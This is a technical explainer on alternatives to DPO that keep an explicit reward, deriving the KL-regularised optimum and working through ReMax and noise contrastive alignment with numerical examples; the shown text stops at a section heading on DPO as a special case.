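# Alternatives to DPO that keep an explicit reward: ReMax, noise contrastive alignment and related methods

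## What does DPO do, and what does it mean to keep an explicit reward?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair labelled. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a shorter alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate network to score responses and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. DPO uses no scoring network. This simplification mattered because many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF for open models when DPO appeared in May 2023, according to Lambert in *Lecture 6*. Many DPO models followed once people had found suitable data and settings that autumn,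 including Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2.

Some alternatives to DPO keep an explicit reward score. In ReMax, a simplified form of reinforcement learning, the language model writes new responses during training and a scoring network rates them. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) uses a stored dataset with several individually rated responses to each prompt. Both methods aim at the same mathematical target as DPO.

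### Response probabilities and preference pairs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one ("learning" may be a single token, or two, "learn" and "-ing"). At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, in light of the prompt and of the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its m tokens:

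π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.36. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and because products get this small, training code adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy and write π for the policy being trained. They also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy π_ref, and the trained policy should not move too far from it.

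A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, a reason and a new deadline. The other advises the student to say that he was busy and that professors have to deal with it. An annotator marks the first as chosen.

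Human feedback can be collected as comparisons between responses or as absolute ratings. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried ratings in early experiments but found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. Tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, which introduced NCA, argue that ratings take less labour: K responses need K ratings but K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses need four ratings or six comparisons. This holds only if annotators judge each pair separately, because ranking four responses in one sitting supplies all six comparisons. The stronger argument for ratings is that a capable model such as GPT-4 can now supply them, and it may not have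 the same difficulty with absolute numbers that people do.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward model

Comparisons are noisy as well. The annotators in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A usable model of preference must therefore predict how often people will choose one response over another, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a reward r, a single number for its quality, and that the probability of a preference depends on the difference between two rewards:

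P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

One way to derive the formula is to assume that a person perceives each response's reward with some random error and picks the response whose reward seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the logistic function σ gives the exact probability of each choice.

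If a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, the model predicts that people prefer A to B 73% of the time and A to D 95% of the time. These predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to all four rewards would not change them.

To train a reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l the loss is

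−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

A reward model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693. The loss drops to 0.313 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and rises to 1.313 if it scores one point lower. The InstructGPT team asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses per prompt, so a ranking of nine produced 36 pairs. Shuffling those pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass, and the team got better accuracy on held-out data by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so the team also set the zero point so that human-written demonstrations score 0 on average.

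DPO inherits the Bradley-Terry model's known inability to represent cyclic preferences. Zeng and colleagues describe three people who each rank three answers consistently, but two of the three prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No assignment of rewards can reproduce this cycle, so reward models and DPO both fail on data pooled from people who disagree in this way. Switching to explicit ratings does not help either, because numerical ratings always put the answers in a consistent order.

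### The objective and its optimum

Given a reward, the obvious aim would be a policy whose responses earn as much of it as possible. Left at that, training goes wrong. Ziegler and colleagues note that a policy trained on a sentiment score alone would drift into incoherent text, and a reward model is only reliable on responses similar to those it was trained on. Developers call the result reward over-optimisation: the score rises while the quality it stands for falls. The standard objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy:

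J(π) = average of r(x, y) over responses from π − α × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The temperature α sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

The best policy under this objective has a formula, and the proof takes only a few lines. Write both terms as one average over responses from π:

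J(π) = average of [r(x, y) − α log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Dividing by −α turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/α = log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/α))]

The right-hand side looks like the inside of another KL divergence, except that the expression in the denominator does not add up to one over all responses. Dividing that expression by its own sum repairs this. The sum is the normaliser,

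Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/α), over all responses y,

and the repaired distribution is

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its lowest value, zero, only when π equals π_opt. So the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

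Suppose the four responses each have probability 1/4 under the reference policy, and set α = 1. Then Z(x) is 2.869, and the optimum looks like this:

| Response | Reward r | π_ref | exp(r) | π_opt | log(π_opt/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 7.389 | 0.644 | 0.946 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 2.718 | 0.237 | −0.054 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.087 | −1.054 |
| D | −1 | 0.25 | 0.368 | 0.032 | −2.054 |

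The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.49 with a KL penalty of 0.44, so the objective is 1.05. A policy that always answered with A would get the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.39, leaving an objective of 0.61, barely better than the reference policy's 0.5. The optimum favours A less sharply at higher temperatures. The probability of A is 0.865 at α = 0.5 but only 0.329 at α = 5.

### How the normaliser cancels

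The optimum is easy to write down for four responses, but a real model has far too many possible responses to sum over when computing Z(x). In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the model chose among 50,257 tokens at each of 24 steps, which allows more than 10¹¹² different continuations even at that short length. In principle, we can estimate Z(x) by averaging exp(r/α) over responses sampled from the reference policy, but a small sample gives a poor estimate. In the example, two draws that happened to be A and B would give an estimate of 5.05, while C and D would give 0.68.

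DPO gets round the problem by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = α log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + α log Z(x)

In the table, adding log Z(x) = 1.054 to the last column does return the rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1. The awkward term is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, for its part, uses only the difference between two rewards, and in a difference the term drops out:

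r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = α log(π_opt(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − α log(π_opt(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The remaining step is to put this difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in the place of π_opt. The scale in front of the logarithms is by convention β, and in this derivation it is the same number as α. The result is the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

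The DPO loss can be computed from the probabilities of two responses under two models. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) takes the place of the reward, so it is called the implicit reward. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a DPO run still fits a reward model. The reward model and the policy are the same network. This substitution doesn't narrow the choice of rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written in this form for some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. These constants don't affect the preferences or the optimum.

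Each training step on the DPO loss pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response y_w and pushes down that of the rejected response y_l, both with the weight β σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and σ is 0.5. Once the implicit reward of the chosen response is 3 higher than that of the rejected one, σ has fallen to 0.047 and the pair has little effect on the update. If it is 3 lower, σ is 0.953. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

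### What DPO leaves out

A preference label records which response is better, but not by how much. "A over B" and "A over D" get the same kind of label even if the second gap is three times the first, and DPO, as Lambert points out, treats every pair as equally important. If a hundred people judged each pair, the gaps could be estimated from their votes, which would split about 73 to 27 for A over B and 95 to 5 for A over D. With a single label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the implicit gap widens, even after the gap between A and B passes its correct value of one.

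A reward model trained on the same single labels has the same difficulty, since it minimises the same loss. It can recover the size of a gap only by generalising across many pairs, and the implicit reward of a DPO policy can in principle do that too. Information about gaps is lost when responses have ratings and developers discard them before training. According to Chen and colleagues, this was common practice with rated datasets. Developers paired the best response to a prompt with a random one from the rest, then dropped the other responses and all the ratings. In the running example, they would keep A and, say, C, and lose the information that B is nearly as good as A and that D is the worst of the four.

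The loss also does not depend on the probability of any response outside the pair. Suppose the only data are votes on A against B, with β = 1. The optimum in the table gives A 2.72 times the probability of B, which matches the votes. A policy with probabilities 0.272, 0.100, 0.100 and 0.528 for A, B, C and D has the same ratio of A to B, so it has the same DPO loss. Yet it gives more than half its probability to D, the worst response, and its average reward is 0.12, below the reference policy's 0.5.

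Zeng and colleagues present a starker case, taken from an earlier comparison of DPO and RLHF. The reference policy splits its probability evenly between the chosen and rejected responses and gives a third response none. A policy that puts half its probability on the third response still minimises the DPO loss, provided the rejected response gets zero. The case is artificial because an ordinary language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but the DPO loss does leave open where probability taken from the rejected response goes. In practice, that depends on how changing the probability of one response affects the network's probabilities for others, and developers have often seen the chosen response lose probability along with the rejected one.

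More pairs narrow the gap. If every response appeared in enough comparisons and the preference labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, minimizing the DPO loss would give the optimum. No dataset has nearly enough comparisons to do this for responses of ordinary length.

DPO also gives up an independent score for new responses. The implicit reward can be computed for any text, but it comes from the network being trained. When that network starts to produce responses that no annotator compared, there is no outside score to check whether they are better. A separate reward model provides one, though it may be wrong, and can also score responses to prompts without human labels. The InstructGPT team trained its reward model on about 33,000 prompts with rankings and used a further 31,000 unlabeled prompts for reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO compares with an explicit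 reward on unfamiliar inputs, and whether a DPO policy could label new data for itself.

### Two ways to keep the number

An explicit reward is a number that a person, a program or a separate model gives to a response. The program can be very simple. Zeng and colleagues describe a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that uses a checker to score answers to mathematics problems. The checker gives 2 points for an answer that matches the known solution, −1.5 for one that does not fully match, and −2 for one that is missing or unreadable. It also adds or subtracts a point for the format. This scoring doesn't require preference pairs. A reward from any of these sources can be used in training in two ways.

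Online methods train on responses sampled from the current policy. The policy writes a response, the scorer returns a reward, and an update raises or lowers the probability of that response accordingly. This update, called a policy gradient, is necessary because text consists of discrete tokens, and the reward cannot be differentiated through the choice of a token. Sampling also avoids computing the normaliser, a sum over all responses, because it estimates the objective J(π) directly. The drawbacks are that developers must generate text throughout training and that each update depends on a few random samples.

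The standard online method before DPO was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ziegler and colleagues and the InstructGPT team both used. In a PPO step, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished response, and the KL penalty is spread over the tokens. A value model estimates from an unfinished response how much reward the policy can expect by the end. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains that the value model typically has the same architecture as the reward model, can start from a copy of it, and learns by minimising the squared error between its estimates and the rewards that followed. Comparing the outcome with the estimate gives each token an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the result was than expected. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and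 a clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set factor in one round. PPO therefore uses four networks (policy, reference policy, reward model and value model) and trains the policy and the value model. ReMax keeps the reward model but replaces the value model with the score of one extra response.

Offline methods, such as DPO and NCA, train on a fixed dataset. NCA converts the ratings of several responses into weights in its loss. With the ratings 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the four responses, such a loss can use the size of every gap and every response, including D as an example of what to avoid. Preference pairs leave out the gap sizes and some of the responses. The scores are already in the dataset, so no reward model has to run during training. However, as in DPO, new responses that the policy generates during training have no scores.

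Whether a method is online is separate from whether its reward is explicit. Lambert lists variants of DPO that sample new responses from the policy during training and have them labelled as new pairs. These variants are online, but their reward is implicit. Ziegler and colleagues use "offline" in an older sense, to describe data collection in which humans compare only samples from the original model. Their policy still trained with PPO on its own samples, so the training was online in the sense used here.

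## How does ReMax train a model on a reward?

ReMax samples one response from the policy and compares its score with that of the greedy response, which the policy produces by taking the most probable token at every step. The update makes the sampled response more probable if it scores higher than the greedy one and less probable if it scores lower. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) builds the method on REINFORCE, a policy gradient algorithm that Williams described in 1992.

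### The REINFORCE gradient

Training adjusts the parameters of the network, a long list of numbers written θ. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction of change in θ that increases the quantity fastest. For one prompt x, the quantity to increase is the average reward:

average reward = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y), over all responses y

The reward of a given response does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities change:

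∇(average reward) = Σ ∇π(y|x) r(x, y)

There are far too many responses to compute this sum, and sampling cannot estimate it in this form because its terms do not carry the probabilities π(y|x) as weights. The log-derivative trick supplies them. By the chain rule, ∇log π(y|x) = ∇π(y|x)/π(y|x), so ∇π(y|x) = π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x). Substituting this into the sum gives

∇(average reward) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) = average of r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) over responses from π

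This average is easy to estimate from sampled responses. The training code multiplies each response's reward by the gradient of the response's log-probability, which is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. Because the reward is only a multiplier, it can come from any source. Li and colleagues point out that this amounts to ordinary training on example texts, except that the policy wrote the examples and each one is weighted by its reward.

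In the running example, suppose the policy has one adjustable score per response, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. When all four probabilities are 1/4, the gradient of log π(A) is 0.75 for A's score and −0.25 for each of the others. If the policy draws A, which has a reward of 2, the update is twice this gradient, times the learning rate. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the average updates over all four possible draws are 0.375 for A, 0.125 for B, −0.125 for C and −0.375 for D.

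The gradient from a single draw can be far from this average. Since a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, the four rewards could just as well be 102, 101, 100 and 99. The average gradient would stay the same, but each draw would strongly raise the probability of whichever response was drawn, including D, and these effects would cancel out only over a very large number of draws. Real rewards vary in a similar way from prompt to prompt. In one batch from Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues saw rewards from −14.25 to 7.25.

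### Subtracting a baseline

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b(x) from the reward. The baseline was part of REINFORCE from the beginning. Lambert quotes Williams's explanation of the name, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability.

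Subtracting b(x) leaves the average update unchanged if the term it adds averages to zero. The proof takes one line:

average of b(x) ∇log π(y|x) = b(x) Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = b(x) Σ ∇π(y|x) = b(x) ∇Σ π(y|x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0

The first step moves b(x) outside the sum, which requires b(x) to be the same for every response y. The next step applies the log-derivative trick in reverse. The probabilities add up to one for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

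A baseline b(x) that predicts the reward poorly makes the gradient estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled response. If the baseline were the sampled response's own reward, the reward minus the baseline would always be zero and the policy would never learn.

The greedy response meets the condition because the prompt and the current parameters determine it before any random draw. It changes during training, but the proof applies to one update at a time, and within an update the greedy score is a fixed number that the training code does not differentiate.

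Sources disagree about whether PPO also meets the condition. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) lists ReMax as satisfying it and PPO as violating it, whereas Li and colleagues call both methods unbiased. The answer depends on how PPO uses its value model. The same proof, applied to a single token, shows that the token's baseline can depend on earlier tokens without biasing the gradient, so a value model used only as a baseline adds no bias. In its usual form, however, PPO also uses the value model's predictions in place of part of the future reward, and errors in those predictions bias the gradient.

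### The algorithm line by line

For each prompt in a batch, ReMax does the following:

1. Sample a response from the policy, drawing each token at random according to its probability.
2. Generate the greedy response to the same prompt.
3. Score both responses with the reward model and subtract the greedy score from the sample's score. The difference is the advantage.
4. Run the policy over the sampled response to compute the log-probability of each token.
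5. Add up these log-probabilities, multiply the sum by the advantage, average over the prompts in the batch and reverse the sign. The result is the loss.
6. Change the parameters by one step that lowers the loss.

ReMax uses only the score of the greedy response and passes no gradient through it. Li and colleagues count six lines of code for the core of the method, compared with more than 30 for PPO. ReMax also removes four settings that have to be tuned in PPO: the clipping range, the coefficient that controls how the advantages use the value model, the value model's learning rate, and the number of passes over each batch.

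All four responses have probability 1/4, so greedy decoding has to break a tie. Suppose it produces B, which makes the baseline 1. The table lists the update for each possible draw, before multiplying by the learning rate.

| Sampled response | Reward | Advantage | Update to A | Update to B | Update to C | Update to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
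| C | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| D | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.375 |

The last row matches the gradient computed without a baseline, as the proof requires. Drawing B has no effect, but B still gains probability on average because some of the probability that C and D lose when drawn goes to B. Adding 100 to every reward would not change the advantages or the updates.

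Step 5 sums the log-probabilities, but Li and colleagues note that ReMax also allows dividing by the number of tokens to stabilise training. The unbiasedness proof does not cover that version, because dividing by the sampled response's length gives the baseline a different weight for different responses. Lambert makes a related point about PPO, where averaging over tokens is a common implementation practice with no formal derivation.

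The greedy baseline that ReMax uses to reduce noise is older than ReMax, although Li and colleagues present it as new. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) used it to train captioning models directly on the metric used to evaluate captions, and for the same reason, to avoid training a second network to predict rewards. A survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning For Sequence to Sequence Models* (2018), gives a loss with the same difference between sampled and greedy reward. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, reported better results from a different baseline without extra computation. Li and colleagues' contribution was to apply the greedy baseline to large language models with a learned reward model and to argue why it should work there.

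As a baseline, the greedy score can also be a poor guide to the policy's typical reward, though this doesn't bias the gradient. Li and colleagues liken the score to the mode of the reward distribution, but the greedy response may not be the most probable one. Suppose the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. If "Yes" has ten equally likely continuations and "No" has only one, the greedy response starts with "Yes" and has probability 0.06, while the response starting with "No" has probability 0.4.

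### Where the KL penalty enters

The loss above maximises reward alone. To optimise J(π), which includes the KL penalty, developers subtract a penalty based on each token's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), from the advantage. Li and colleagues describe two versions. The one-step version subtracts α times the token's own log-ratio. The full-step version, which PPO uses, subtracts α times the sum of the log-ratios of that token and all later ones. The full-step version penalises divergence more strongly, but Li and colleagues find it noisier and harder to optimise.

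The two versions also differ in what they optimise. An early token can lead the policy into text that the reference policy would hardly ever write. Only the full-step version penalises the early token for that later divergence and gives an unbiased gradient of J(π). Huang and colleagues prove unbiasedness for a penalty based on the log-ratio of the whole response. Their formula differs from the full-step version only by the log-ratios of earlier tokens, whose contribution to the gradient averages to zero, as a baseline's does.

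The running example shows how the penalty stops training at the optimum. Suppose each response is a single token and α = 1. At the optimum, A has probability 0.644, so it is now the greedy response and the baseline is 2. Each response's total is its advantage minus its penalty. A has an advantage of 0 and a penalty of 0.946, which gives −0.946. D has an advantage of −3 and a penalty of −2.054, which also gives −0.946, as do B and C. A multiplier that is equal for all responses has no effect on average, so the policy stays at the optimum apart from random movement. Some of that movement could be avoided by adding the greedy response's penalty to the ReMax baseline, which contains only its reward. All four totals would then be zero.

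Many developers of reasoning models now leave out the penalty, according to Lambert. ReMax still works without it, but then it aims for the policy with the highest average reward, which in the example always answers with A.

### When the policy becomes confident

Suppose training has gone wrong and the policy gives B a probability of 97% and the other responses 1% each. B is the greedy response, so on average 97 of every 100 draws have an advantage of zero and don't change the policy. A is drawn only about once in every 100, and the average update to its score is about 0.01, compared with 0.375 at the start.

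Policy gradient methods in general are slow to correct a policy that gives a wrong answer high probability. Changing the baseline would not help, since no valid baseline alters the average update. Li and colleagues prove that ReMax converges to a stationary point, where the average gradient is zero, if the learning rate decreases suitably. But a policy that always answers with B is also a stationary point, so the proof does not rule out converging to it.

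A long sampled response rarely matches the greedy one. If the most probable token has probability 0.99 at every step, a sample of 100 tokens matches the greedy response 37% of the time and a sample of 1,000 tokens almost never does. The advantage can still be zero if both responses get the same score. This is rare with a reward model, whose scores vary continuously, but common with a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the greedy answer is correct, correct samples have an advantage of 0 and wrong ones −1, so ReMax learns from that prompt only by making wrong answers less likely. If the greedy answer is wrong, it learns only from correct samples.

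Li and colleagues show that, for a choice between two responses, the greedy baseline may even add noise once the better response dominates. They see this as a possible advantage because slow progress at that stage protects against reward over-optimisation. This argument is weak because a policy can become confident in a mediocre response, as with B above, long before it finds the responses the reward model scores highest, and noise slows useful updates as much as harmful ones. A KL penalty limits over-optimisation more directly.

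### Why ReMax has no value model

In reinforcement learning, a value model is useful when trying out a policy is slow, because its estimates save waiting for each attempt to end. It also helps when the environment is random, because it averages over many possible outcomes. Li and colleagues argue that RLHF can drop the value model because simulation is fast, transitions are deterministic and the whole response gets a single reward. They contrast this with the video game StarCraft II, where matches are long, the opponent is unpredictable and rewards can arrive throughout. The three properties describe chat training well, but they hold less well for models that reason at length or use tools.

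Fast simulation means that a model can quickly generate a complete response and have it scored. Li and colleagues say this takes at most about ten seconds for models below 7 billion parameters. Reasoning models, however, can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. If a response of 512 tokens takes ten seconds, one of 32,000 tokens takes more than ten minutes at the same speed, and running a test suite or waiting for web pages adds to that. Slow generation particularly affects ReMax because it generates a second response for every sample to avoid training a value model, a tradeoff that gets worse as responses get longer.

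Transitions are deterministic when the current text and the next token fully determine the policy's next input. This is true of a chain of reasoning of any length, since each token is added to the text. It is often not true of tool use, because a search engine may return different pages on different days and a simulated user may reply differently to the same question.

Randomness in the environment's responses does not invalidate the REINFORCE gradient. In Lambert's derivation, the probability of a whole interaction includes these responses, but they do not depend on the policy's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient. The training code must therefore sum log-probabilities only over the tokens the policy wrote, leaving out the tool's output. The randomness does make the baseline noisier, because the greedy attempt may score well or badly by luck. The greedy attempt also has to run separately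 from the sampled one. If they share a file system, for example, one can change the other's result, and the baseline is no longer independent of the sample.

Many reasoning tasks still give a single reward at the end, from a checker that looks only at the final answer. Apart from the KL penalty, ReMax gives every token in the response the same advantage, even when there are thousands of tokens. If a long solution contains one fatal mistake, ReMax lowers the probability of the correct steps as well, and that probability recovers only if those steps also appear in enough successful samples. A value model could in principle identify where the solution went wrong if its predictions were accurate, but Lambert notes that researchers have no established best practice for training one from a language model. Tool use can also provide rewards along the way, such as for a passed test, and the argument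 from a single final reward does not apply there.

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* describes a way to get a separate baseline for each token without a value model. The policy completes the text greedily from every point in the sampled response, and the score of each completion becomes the baseline for the next token. The gradient remains unbiased. The extra completions are manageable for a caption of a dozen words, but a long chain of reasoning would need thousands of them.

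ReMax works for reasoning training. Huang and colleagues used it to train the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, and improved the result by adapting the learning rate to the noise in the gradient. It is much less clear whether ReMax works for tool use, and Li and colleagues accept that general reinforcement learning tasks may still need a value model.

### How ReMax differs from DPO

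Unlike DPO, the ReMax update depends on neither the Bradley-Terry model nor a KL penalty, as Li and colleagues point out. It takes any number as a reward. But they trained their own reward model on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, so their reward still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and cannot represent cyclic preferences. The assumption disappears only when the reward comes from another source, such as a checker. The freedom from the KL penalty is more substantial, because DPO derives its implicit reward from the optimum of the penalised objective and has no equivalent formula without the penalty.

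Li and colleagues also claim that ReMax can use a reward model that somebody else has trained, on prompts that have no preference labels. They did this with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, using the openly available reward model UltraRM-13B and, in one run, prompts from real users. DPO can also make use of such a reward model and unlabelled prompts, although they describe this as impossible. Developers can sample two responses to each prompt, use the reward model to pick the better one and train DPO on the resulting pairs. This procedure discards the size of the difference between the two scores.

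The clearest difference between ReMax and DPO on a fixed dataset is that ReMax trains on fresh samples. As the previous section showed, DPO can end up with a policy that gives D a probability of 0.528 when the only votes compare A with B. Under ReMax, D would be the greedy response, with a score of −1. Sampling D would have no effect, but sampling A would give an advantage of 3, B would give 2 and C would give 1. Every update that changes the policy would therefore lower D's probability. Variants of DPO that keep sampling new pairs can also correct this mistake.

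The reference term in DPO's implicit reward, log π_ref(y|x), depends on the response, which a baseline by definition must not. It therefore doesn't fit the analogy Li and colleagues suggest, of a fixed baseline that adapts to the prompt but not to the progress of training. If the term depended only on the prompt, it would cancel in the DPO loss, as the normaliser does, and have no effect.

Removing the reference term also changes the target of training, which removing a baseline does not. If the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.4, then with α = 1 and rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, the optimal policy makes A 0.68 times as probable as B. Without the reference term, DPO's target policy would make A 2.72 times as probable as B. The analogy is right only in that the reference policy stays fixed during training while the greedy score changes with the policy.

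A better counterpart to the baseline in DPO is the other response in the pair. Suppose a policy gradient method drew two responses, y₁ and y₂, and used the reward of each as the baseline for the other. Its update would be proportional to

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) × (∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x))

The DPO update has the same second factor, where y₁ is the chosen response and y₂ is the rejected one. It replaces the difference in rewards with a weight that depends on how far the policy already separates the two responses.

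## How does noise contrastive alignment learn from scored responses?

Chen and colleagues give two versions of noise contrastive alignment, InfoNCA and NCA. Both learn from scored responses by classifying whether a response came from the optimal policy π_opt or the reference policy π_ref. The rewards determine the correct probability of each source.

### Learning a distribution by telling it from noise

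The underlying technique, noise contrastive estimation, comes from *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010). Suppose a researcher has samples from an unknown distribution p and can draw more samples from a known distribution n, the noise. She mixes the two in equal numbers and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The best possible classifier attributes a sample y to p with probability

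p(y) / (p(y) + n(y)) = σ(log(p(y)/n(y)))

The classifier's score before it applies σ is therefore log(p(y)/n(y)), and adding the known log n(y) gives log p(y).

The technique was meant for models whose outputs do not add up to one and whose normaliser is impractical to compute. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a distribution, cannot treat the normaliser as another parameter to learn, because training could then raise the likelihood of the data without limit by scaling up every output. Training a classifier avoids this problem because scaling up every output makes it mistake noise for data. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) proves that the best solution adds up to one without any constraint, as long as the noise can produce everything the data can.

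Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, used a variant called InfoNCE to train networks on speech, images and text. The classifier receives several samples, exactly one of them from p, and has to pick it out. Adding the same constant to every score leaves its answer unchanged, so InfoNCE learns the ratio p(y)/n(y) only up to a constant factor, regardless of the number of noise samples.

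In alignment, the noise is π_ref and the distribution to learn is π_opt. Nobody has samples from π_opt, but its formula gives the ratio between the two distributions: π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/α)/Z(x). A response's reward therefore determines how likely it is to have come from π_opt.

### InfoNCA: which of the responses came from the optimal policy?

InfoNCA follows InfoNCE. Imagine K responses to one prompt, one from π_opt and the other K − 1 from π_ref, in random order. If response i is the one from π_opt, the probability of the whole set is

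π_opt(y_i|x) × (product of π_ref(y_j|x) over all other j) = [π_opt(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)] × (product of π_ref(y_j|x) over all j)

The last product is the same whichever response came from π_opt, so by Bayes' rule it cancels. The normaliser Z(x) cancels too. What remains is the probability that response i is the right one:

s_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ exp(r_j/α)

Chen and colleagues call these probabilities soft labels. The policy in training implies its own version of them, with π in place of π_opt. Write u_i for the implicit reward β log(π(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)). The policy's probability for response i is then

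q_i = exp(u_i) / Σ exp(u_j)

The InfoNCA loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities:

−Σ s_i log q_i

A real dataset contains no response from π_opt, so Chen and colleagues use importance sampling. They average over sets drawn entirely from π_ref and weight response i by exp(r_i/α)/Z(x), which corrects for the difference between the two policies. They then estimate Z(x) by the average of exp(r/α) over the K responses, and the weights become the soft labels.

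Each training step pushes u_i up in proportion to s_i − q_i. At the start the policy equals the reference policy, so every q_i is 1/K. The running example has four responses, and its first pushes depend on the temperature:

| Response | Reward | Soft label, α = 1 | First push | Soft label, α = 2 | First push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.644 | +0.394 | 0.455 | +0.205 |
| B | 1 | 0.237 | −0.013 | 0.276 | +0.026 |
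| C | 0 | 0.087 | −0.163 | 0.167 | −0.083 |
| D | −1 | 0.032 | −0.218 | 0.102 | −0.148 |

B is the second-best response in both cases, and its reward is above the average of 0.5. At α = 1 the loss still pushes B down slightly, because A's exponential is so large that B's falls below the average of the exponentials. At α = 2 the exponentials are closer together, so the loss pushes B up.

The loss starts at log 4, or 1.386, and at α = 1 it cannot fall below 0.948, the entropy of the soft labels. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities reaches zero at the optimum, but the cross-entropy loss does not, contrary to what Chen and colleagues write.

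### DPO as a special case

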